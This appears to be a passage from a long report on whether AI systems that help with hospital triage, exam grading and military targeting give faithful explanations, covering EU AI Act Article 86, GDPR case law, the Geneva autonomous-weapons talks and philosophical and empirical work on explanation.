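A hospital can check for hidden influences by running altered copies of its own past cases, but detecting small effects takes many cases. Arcuschin and colleagues used up to 2,500 files to detect shifts of a few percentage points. Large effects can be found even in a single case. If the woman's family suspects that her age counted against her, the hospital could run her case 20 times unchanged and 20 times with only her age changed. If the model chose the man in 19 of the first 20 runs and 6 of the second 20, her age affected the result, regardless of the model's written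 reasons.

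## Who has a legal right to an explanation

A family who suspect that a hospital's software ranked a patient lower because of her age can ask how it reached its ranking, but whether the hospital has to answer depends on where they live and what kind of software it used. Pupils and many patients in the European Union nominally have a right to an explanation, although the EU has postponed most of the rules that would support it. In war, states and armies owe the relevant duties mostly to each other and to their own commanders.

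### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Article 86*, in the current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask for an explanation if an organisation made a decision about her based on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. She must also believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, but she doesn't have to show that the system made a mistake.

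The organisation that used the system then owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This duty should cover systems that support a decision as well as those that make it, because a doctor who reads a ranking and then chooses a patient has still relied on the system's output.

Annex III lists uses of AI, so the right depends heavily on what a system is for.

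| System | Its place in the Act | Does Article 86 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that marks exams or decides admissions | Annex III, education | Yes |
| Webcam software that looks for cheating in an exam | Annex III, education | Yes |
| AI-text detector used on coursework | Unclear, because the entry on cheating covers behaviour "during tests" | Unclear |
| Software that ranks emergency patients | Annex III, essential services | Yes |
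| Scan-reading software regulated as a medical device | Annex I, product safety | Not unless Annex III also lists its use |
| Targeting software used only by armed forces | Outside the Act, under Article 2 | No |

The gap for medical devices is hard to defend. A student could demand an explanation if software turned her down for a course, but a patient could not if software missed her tumour. Safety checks before a device goes on sale may protect the patient from bad products, but she can't learn from them what happened with her scan.

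Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. An AI system that ranks casualties in a field hospital is therefore exempt, while the same system in a city hospital after an earthquake would come under the Act.

The Act may also not cover the simplest systems. Software that only carries out rules people wrote doesn't count as AI under the Act, so a points table like New York's ventilator tiers probably falls outside it. Article 86 gives the right to an explanation to the person subject to the decision and doesn't mention relatives. If the patient has died, which is when a family is most likely to ask about triage, a hospital could argue that nobody is left to exercise that right.

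### Postponed until December 2027

The high-risk obligations do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was less than a week before many of the obligations were due to start. For Annex III systems, the law postponed the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The main reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, is that companies were still waiting for the technical standards that would show them how to comply.

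Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, outside the postponed sections, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its original starting date as 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, a student could use it today. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, so a university could reply that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Both readings are reasonable, and a court may have to choose between them.

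Even if the student won that argument, the delay would weaken her position. The postponed sections require organisations to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Without these duties, she might not know she had anything to ask about, and the university might have no records to answer from.

### Data protection law and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

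People in the EU have had an older right since 2018 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It also entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rules can cover even a fixed formula, because they don't depend on whether the software counts as AI. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it therefore "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

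In February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what counts as "meaningful information". A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The credit company could not meet this duty by sending her a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation, but it might meet it by telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

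The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. This mattered here because the credit company had given the customer information suggesting that her credit was good, although she had failed the credit check. An institution that passed on a language model's written reasons would also risk giving an unfaithful explanation.

The Court also ruled that a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. Under this rule, it would not have been enough for NaviHealth to tell a hospital employee that its explanations were "proprietary", as it reportedly did.

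Telling people how different data would have changed the result works well for credit, where most of the inputs are facts about the applicant. It would have worked badly for England's 2020 exam grades. Amina, the invented chemistry pupil, was already top of her teachers' list. If her GCSE results were in the top band too, no change in her own data would have raised her grade. But her grade would have risen if just one of the school's 60 earlier pupils had got an A*. The formula would then have given an A* to 1/60 + 0.9 × (3% − 2%) = 2.6 per cent of her class, or 0.51 of a pupil, which rounds up to one.

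Like "alone" in Medicare's rule, the word "solely" in the GDPR could let an organization avoid the rule by adding a token human sign-off. The Court narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a triage ranking that doctors almost always follow might count as an automated decision, though the Court has not said so.

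British pupils and liver patients can't use Article 86, because the United Kingdom has left the EU. The UK's version of the GDPR, which Parliament loosened in 2025, still lets people contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An exam board could argue that teachers' rankings counted as meaningful involvement. The United States has no general equivalent, so patients there depend on narrower rules such as Medicare's.

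### Reviews of new weapons

In war, international law's nearest equivalent to a right to an explanation is the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. A state carries out the review itself and has no duty to publish it. The review takes place before anyone uses the weapon, so it can't explain a particular strike.

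It isn't settled which software needs a review. In September 2026, states meeting in Geneva described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without a human operator's intervention. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that, read literally, this could include sensors and analysis software just because they might feed data to such a weapon, though Sari doubts that the negotiators clearly intended this. On the literal reading, software like Maven might need a review if an army connected it to such a weapon.

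### The Pentagon's rules

Traceability is one of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. It requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and to be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. A commander could use these records to find out why software recommended a building as a target, but the principle doesn't entitle the people inside the building to an explanation.

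The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last reissued in 2023, requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. This requirement and the wider policy are now in doubt. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" a requirement of this kind. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June, and the Pentagon had not released the update by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, in which the Indian news agency IANS recounts reporting by The Washington Post. Until the Pentagon publishes it, outsiders can't tell how much human judgement the directive will require.

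### What the Geneva negotiators deleted

The Geneva text came out of three years of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The members adopted the text by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September, but it is not binding. The official version is the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

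The July 2026 draft would have gone some way towards explanation. It required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). An automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 3 September the chair told delegates that some governments did not accept these as agreed legal terms, and offered clarifications so that the terms could stay in the draft.

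That attempt failed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text contains none of the four terms, and that negotiators also cut its reference to ethical considerations. It names Russia and the United States among the governments that insisted on weakening the text. According to the chair's later summary, the text still requires that people can understand how such a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Negotiators also kept the statement that complying with the law requires human control and judgement.

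According to IANS, the Post reported that American and Russian diplomats also removed a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. It is unclear which words this refers to. The closest passage in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiators' December draft, would have had states ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly regarding the effects of how a weapon identifies and attacks targets. An officer might have met that standard by assessing a whole mission in advance, so this wording did not clearly require a check on each target.

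Russia holds that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that each state should decide how its people control them. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and requires nobody to share source code or training data. Armies do need secrecy, since a detailed public account of how software finds launchers would help an enemy hide them. But the EU Court's answer to trade secrets could be adapted so that an independent body examines the classified records and tells the families what it safely can.

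In November the treaty's members met again to decide what to do with the text. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the members agreed only to continue work for another two years.

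### Whom the military duties protect

Restoring every deleted word would still not have given the people under attack a right to an explanation. The December draft calls for "understandable human-machine interfaces", which help the operator, and for training, which helps the chain of command. It also requires "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting strikes that may have broken the law, but it does not require a state to tell the injured or the bereaved what an investigation found.

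Civilians benefit indirectly, since a commander who understands a system's limits may refuse a bad recommendation and a prosecutor may use the system's records. But a family can't make either happen. A relative of someone killed at the Minab school could file a request under the US Freedom of Information Act, which is open to foreigners, but the Act exempts properly classified material.

European human rights law goes further than the laws of war. In Hanan v. Germany (2021), a father complained that Germany had inadequately investigated an airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that a German colonel had ordered and that had killed his two sons. The European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty to investigate effectively and had met it. That duty includes involving relatives as far as their legitimate interests require. It is the nearest thing a bereaved family has to a right to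 an explanation, but it binds only members of the Council of Europe, which do not include the United States or Israel.

### A complete explanation with no justification

Suppose the hospital with one ventilator tells the dead woman's family that the system put the man first because he stood to gain more. That explanation might well satisfy Article 86, but it doesn't tell them why the hospital ranks patients by how much they stand to gain. Even if "the main elements of the decision" include that policy, the hospital only has to state it, not justify it.

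An explanation can still lead to a remedy. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide from Austria's social affairs ministry, notes that people often need one before they can claim compensation or go to court. If the explanation shows that a score counted a patient's ethnicity, she can use discrimination law. But many value judgements in these systems are probably lawful, such as counting lives instead of years of life or stopping the count after five years. Anyone who objects to one has to persuade the institution or the government to change it. English pupils did so in 2020 by protesting, after Ofqual had published its formula.

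Article 27 is the part of the AI Act that comes closest to requiring a justification. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies must assess how the systems could affect people's fundamental rights. They must send the results to a regulator but do not have to give them to the patient or pupil. Article 27 is also in the postponed part of the Act.

In Gaza, even relatives who received a complete explanation of a strike might learn how many civilian deaths the army had permitted but not why anyone had considered that number acceptable.

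## The argument for transparent moral reasoning and the objections to it

The case for transparent moral reasoning rests on three premises: high-stakes decisions involve value judgements, people are entitled to a say in which values an AI system applies, and they can check those values only if the system's explanations are faithful. If all three hold, a system that helps choose which patients to treat or which targets to strike should reflect people's values and give its real reasons.

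The first premise is the easiest to defend. The designers of the British liver score chose to count only five years of survival, and an army decided that 15 civilian deaths were acceptable when killing a junior militant. No amount of data could have settled either question. Philosophers and researchers disagree much more about the other two premises.

### What Americans said they wanted

Keswani and colleagues defend a version of the second premise that concerns the people who use AI. They claim that some people, organisations and governments may trust an AI to act for them when the stakes are high only if it reasons as they do, though they don't claim that such an AI is always best. To find out whether people want such a system, they surveyed 150 Americans online and excluded eight who answered unusually fast or slowly.

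Participants read about three types of AI. The first could not accurately say how it had reached its decision. The second explained itself truthfully, but its reasoning could feel foreign. The third also explained itself truthfully, and its designers had made it approach problems as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. For each of 16 tasks, participants picked the type they would rely on or said they had no preference.

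A statistically significant majority chose the human-like AI for five of the tasks, including advice on a moral dilemma, bail, military targeting and the allocation of scarce medical treatment. People leaned towards the AI whose reasoning seemed foreign for software faults and card fraud, and they were least likely to have a preference when the task was predicting the weather or scheduling meetings.

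The wording may have favoured the human-like AI, since few people would reject thoughtfulness. It also described how a sensible person in general would reason, not how the participant would. When the researchers asked directly about an AI that decides as the participant would with enough time and information, just over a quarter called this essential for allocating kidneys or steering a car in an emergency, and about another quarter called it very desirable.

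Keswani and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would increase their trust in an AI when the stakes were low and when they were high. The rating for a clear explanation was 0.80 points higher when the stakes were high. The rating for making the same decision as the participant was 0.37 points higher, the smallest increase of the five. The survey therefore supports the demand for understandable explanations more strongly than the demand for an AI that resembles its user.

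Participants also had to assume that all three systems were equally accurate. That is a sensible way to isolate a preference, but it doesn't show how much accuracy people would give up for it. If the human-like system got 900 of 1,000 triage decisions right and the foreign-seeming one got 930, we can't know from the survey how many people would accept the 30 extra mistakes, and most participants called accuracy essential. Keswani and colleagues accept that a dramatic difference in accuracy could justify choosing the foreign-seeming system. They reply that nobody has shown the trade-off to be unavoidable, and cite models of people's kidney choices that were easy to follow and lost no accuracy. But those models accurately predicted people's choices, which is different from saving the most patients.

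### Why institutions might owe people an explanation

A right to an explanation needs a stronger basis than wanting one. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases it on "informed self-advocacy", or people's ability to influence the rules they live under, plan around them and challenge mistakes. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this because nobody tells him what he is accused of or how the court works. This ability matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't easily avoid them, such as a health service or an exam board.

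Vredenburgh gives the example of Australian software used to find people who had claimed too much in benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. The software would calculate that she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight of her claim and send her a debt notice. If she knows the rule, she can see the mistake at once and prove it with her payslips, without reading the code.

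Vredenburgh argues that an institution must disclose its main reasons for a rule as well as the rule itself, so this right includes a good deal of justification. A clue that something went wrong is often not enough. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was rejected for a series of low-skilled jobs. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants would not have known what to do with the same clue.

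Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to get what people need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch a wrong decision, but think this happens too rarely to support a right. The algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness supports their view, because no patient could have found its bias from an explanation of her own score. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the records of many patients.

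American nursing-home care supports Vredenburgh's side. An audit of average error rates would not have revealed whether Frances Walter could dress herself, because that was a fact about one woman. Wrong refusals also do not look rare there, since insurers reversed 95 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed.

Cordasco and Véliz argue that in some decisions, people discover the right criteria only as they go. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is deteriorating before she can say why, and if she could act only on reasons that others can verify, she would act later. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may require an explanation in particular cases. Their objection hardly applies to the liver score or England's exam formula, because people had set the criteria in advance.

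Self-advocacy also fits war badly, because a man on Lavender's list can't appeal before the bomb falls. Grant and colleagues offer a better basis for his case with due consideration, a duty to use procedures that respond properly to the moral claims of the people affected. An innocent defendant, for instance, has a claim to go free, so a court must provide safeguards such as a competent lawyer to keep the risk of a wrongful conviction low. Similarly, a civilian has a claim not to be attacked. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male has hardly considered that claim, even if he later discloses everything he did. The officer needs an explanation before the strike, so that he knows whether the software marked the man for commanding a unit or for changing his phone.

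Grant and colleagues also show why a summary of the rules may not be enough. They imagine a court's risk software that works sensibly except that it rates anyone named Aloysius as extremely dangerous. The name is so rare that an accurate description of the software's general behaviour would leave this out. Vredenburgh thinks high-level rules are usually enough, even if they only approximate a complex model. Such rules might be adequate for a public debate about the software, but they wouldn't help someone named Aloysius, because they would omit the reason for his rating.

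### Whose values should count?

The second premise does not specify which people have the claim. For the detailed questions about kidneys, Keswani and colleagues asked participants to imagine being a hospital administrator, but their bail question asked about "your eligibility", putting participants in the defendant's place. Someone might well want a kidney system to reflect her own priorities but not want a bail system to reflect anyone's.

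The best argument for software that copies the decision-maker's values is that she has to answer for the result. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that a person who approves a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it acts as a tool of the system, and can only defend herself by saying that the AI recommended it. If she knows the reasons, she can adopt them as her own or reject them. This shows that she needs reasons she can judge, but not that the software should copy her values.

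Medics accept some differences in values more readily than others when they delegate. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who would take more or less personal risk than they would, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in triage were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favoured their own side.

The affected person's values have the strongest claim when a decision mainly concerns her own life. But those values can't settle conflicts between people. If two patients want the same ventilator, the hospital needs a rule it can defend to both of them and to the public that pays for the hospital. Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them. That gives the public a claim to an explanation even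 when no patient has complained.

The developer's values have the weakest claim to guide an AI's decisions, but they apply by default when nobody chooses others. A hospital that installs a language model without testing its priorities will get whatever priorities the model's training produced. Still, a developer may know better than its customers what its product can't do safely, which was part of Anthropic's argument in its dispute with the Pentagon. In war, the people under attack have no say in whose values the AI follows, so the law has to protect them.

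### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

Nearly everyone agrees that an unconscious patient's own wishes should guide decisions about her life support, but those wishes can be hard to find out. Doctors usually ask a relative, and relatives are often wrong. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, combined 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates answered the same questions about hypothetical illnesses. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

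Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a "patient preference predictor". Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various conditions, then use facts such as age and sex to predict what an unconscious patient would choose. Earp and colleagues (2024) suggested a personalised version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own emails, posts and past medical decisions.

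Suppose 100 patients have the same condition, and 80 of them would refuse a ventilator if they could speak. A predictor that knows only this will recommend refusal every time. It will be right about those 80 and wrong about the 20 who would want one. The patients' relatives would be right about only 68 of the 100, but they would probably recognise some of the 20 who would want a ventilator.

Critics object that the preferences of similar people are not the patient's own reasons. Sharadin (2018) compares the problem to relying on bare statistics in court, where most people would hesitate to find a man liable only because most men like him are. The personalised version partly meets this objection because it draws on the patient's own writing. But an email she wrote at 40 may not express what she wants at 70, and few people write about ventilators. A language model could also produce a moving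 paragraph in her style that nothing in her writing supports, and her family would be too distressed to question it.

Researchers can check these predictors against what people say about imaginary illnesses, but they can't ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction was right. Some patients would also rather have their husband or wife decide, even at the risk of a mistake, and a predictor trained only on treatment choices would miss that preference. A predictor would be more useful as a second opinion that cites its evidence, such as a two-year-old letter in which the patient refused ventilation. The family could read the letter and judge whether she still meant it.

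### Accuracy before explanation

Doctors often can't explain why their methods work. Grant and colleagues discuss the philosopher Alex John London, who argues from this that doctors don't owe patients that sort of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and patients trusted it because it worked. Persuasive explanations have also done great harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

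A hospital that rejects the most accurate scan-reading software because nobody can explain it may miss cancers it could have treated. This is a powerful objection to requiring transparency when someone can later check the answer, as doctors can check a tumour diagnosis with a biopsy. The objection is weaker for moral decisions, such as whether to save the most lives or the most years of life, because no test can show whether the hospital chose correctly.

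Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, accept that organ allocation raises a moral question, and conclude that it calls for a justification instead of an explanation. They imagine a simple, fully transparent formula that weighs all the right factors but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for owning a red sports car. Understanding this formula would make people trust it less. In their view, a reliable system with a good enough moral justification deserves trust even if nobody can explain how it works.

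They are right that transparency doesn't make a rule fair, but their example also shows why a justification needs a faithful explanation beside it. A hospital could publish an excellent defence of ranking patients by need and benefit, and people would keep trusting the formula until somebody discovered the sports car's role in it.

A system that predicts one thing accurately can also mislead people who use it to decide something else. Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as safer than average because, in the records, fewer of them had died after hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used these predictions to decide whom to send home could have killed patients with asthma. Defenders of accuracy reply that a hospital should test a system on the exact decision it will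 be used for. This is good advice, including for nH Predict's discharge dates. But people can notice much more easily that a system predicts the wrong thing if they can see what it has learned.

### A higher standard than for people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold software to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks their argument into two premises:

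1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.

Some evidence supports their suspicion. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object more to opaque algorithms than to human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. A surgeon who says she chose a patient for medical reasons may not know how much his resemblance to her brother affected her.

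Hill rejects the argument, and the second premise looks weak. If surgeons and software are equally opaque, perhaps hospitals should demand more from both. Courts already make judges write down their reasons, although judges can deceive themselves like anyone else.

There are also good reasons to hold software to a higher standard than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for two kinds of situation. A single flawed formula can affect a whole country's patients. Software is also easier to test, because testers can rerun a case with only the patient's age changed, whereas a surgeon can't forget the first version before deciding again.

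Zerilli and colleagues are still right to insist on a fair comparison. The family of a patient who was refused a ventilator should compare the software's explanation with what a tired doctor would have told them, not with what an ideal doctor would have said.

### If the values are prejudiced

A system that reflects people's values will reflect their prejudices too, such as a medic's loyalty to her own unit.

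Keswani and colleagues reply that an AI should follow the reasoning people endorse, which may differ from the pattern in their choices. They imagine a hiring manager who says she values a range of educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. The software could show her the conflict and prompt her to change either its model or her decisions. DeVita explains in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg go further. They would combine people's survey answers with ethical rules and remove the influence of features, such as race, that are morally irrelevant to who should get a kidney.

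These remedies work for people who regret their biases. A manager who is proud of preferring elite graduates will leave that preference in the software. Somebody then has to overrule her, so matching people's values can't be the only requirement. Faithful explanation helps by exposing the values that need overruling. If the only explanation is that the system chose "the best candidate", nobody will know there is anything to correct.

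### Gaming and secrecy

People can exploit a rule once they know it. If a transplant score gives points for being in hospital, a doctor can move her patient up the list by admitting him. Vredenburgh proposes telling people what causes the desired result instead of which proxies the institution measures. A university that wants to rise in a ranking might build a gym because the ranking counts gyms. If it knows what actually improves students' welfare, it has some reason to do that instead. This is only partly convincing, because a university that cares mainly about its rank will still want to know whether gyms count. Institutions can also choose measurements that are much harder to manipulate, such as blood sodium level instead of hospital admission.

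Armies have a stronger case for secrecy. If an enemy learned that officers could risk no more than 20 civilian lives to kill a commander, it could keep 21 civilians near each of its commanders. De Laat (2018) concludes in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* that full transparency is feasible only towards oversight bodies, and that extending it to the public is normally unwise.

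This would protect both targeting software and cheating detectors, but it would leave affected people dependent on the inspector, as the Minab families have been. An institution that must hide its thresholds can usually publish its goals, who checks the system and what the checks found.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help doctors notice when software is wrong. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for diagnoses. In some cases the clinicians also saw an AI model's predictions, either alone or with an explanatory heat map marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, including one that tended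 to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

| What clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models, and even that gain could have been due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that an AI model could be biased in this way, so many of them may not have been looking for it.

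A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not why, and a better explanation might do more. Chanda and colleagues (2024) gave dermatologists a system that explained its melanoma diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. The explanations increased the dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but did not make them more accurate than seeing the AI's diagnosis alone. Keswani and colleagues point out that trust was higher when the system's reasons overlapped with the dermatologist's own. That is encouraging for anyone who wants doctors to adopt AI, but worrying if the doctor and the system make the same mistake.

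Broader evidence is no more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments on people working with AI and found no clear sign that explanations improved their joint performance. Keswani and colleagues cite a finding that researchers have tested fewer than 1 per cent of explanation methods for whether people understand them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians more accurate and help them justify their decisions. That may be true of some tools, but a hospital would need to test the one it plans to buy.

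Moral advice may be even harder to resist. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found that people facing a moral dilemma followed advice about as readily when it came without an argument as when it came with one, whether they thought it was from a chatbot or a human adviser. The researchers suspect that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, a triage system's reasons may do little to protect a patient, because the doctor reading them is relieved not to have to decide.

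These experiments are strong evidence against relying on explanations as a safeguard at the moment of decision, but weaker evidence about their value afterwards. A clinician in an experiment has a few minutes and no particular reason to distrust the software, while a patient's lawyer has weeks, access to other experts and a strong motive to find the flaw. Institutions should give people faithful explanations for later review, and should not tell them that a doctor who saw a heat map has already caught the errors.

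### Decisions some people would keep from machines

Some critics would refuse to delegate certain decisions to a machine however transparent its reasoning was. One of them, DeVita, argues that moral knowledge comes from living among other people, which software can't do. In an overwhelmed emergency room, doctors move back and forth between medical facts and what they owe each patient, and DeVita thinks this mixture is too complex to compute. The claim about complexity is partly a prediction about technology, and a system that outperformed doctors in realistic trials would count against it.

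The philosophical objection to delegating moral decisions to machines applies however capable the machines are. Elke Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. To be responsible is to answer to the people one's actions affect, and to treat them as human beings instead of datapoints. On this view, even if a targeting system met every legal requirement and reported its reasons perfectly, nobody would have faced the decision to kill.

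Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it objects to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News.

The obvious objection is that refusing to let software make these decisions can lead to more deaths. Suppose officers misidentify 10 targets in every 100 and software misidentifies 5. An army that leaves the decision to officers will strike five more wrong targets per 100, and the victims' families could reasonably question whether the principle justified those deaths. But this assumes that the number of strikes stays the same. If software lets the army attack 300 targets instead of 100, it will hit 15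 wrong ones instead of 10. In Gaza and Iran, armies reportedly used much of the time they saved to add targets.

Keeping a human in charge also requires giving the person who will answer for a strike time to think, the authority to refuse and a truthful account of why the software chose the target. The quick sign-off that Lavender's reviewers described is not enough. So even people who would never let a machine decide to kill have reason to demand faithful explanations from the machines that advise.

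Armies might also use AI to enforce moral rules that people have already set. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) report five studies in which people rated AI more highly than humans at upholding moral rules set by others, because they didn't suspect it of ulterior motives. The participants were judging businesses, but the idea also applies to armies. Software could block a strike when the intelligence is years old and leave every decision to attack to a person. If it blocked too many strikes, the army would miss some lawful targets, but the software would never choose whom to kill.

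A hospital with one ventilator can't divide the work that way, because refusing it to one patient means giving it to the other. If the hospital switched the software off, the doctor on duty would still have to choose between the woman and the man, and both families could still ask her why.
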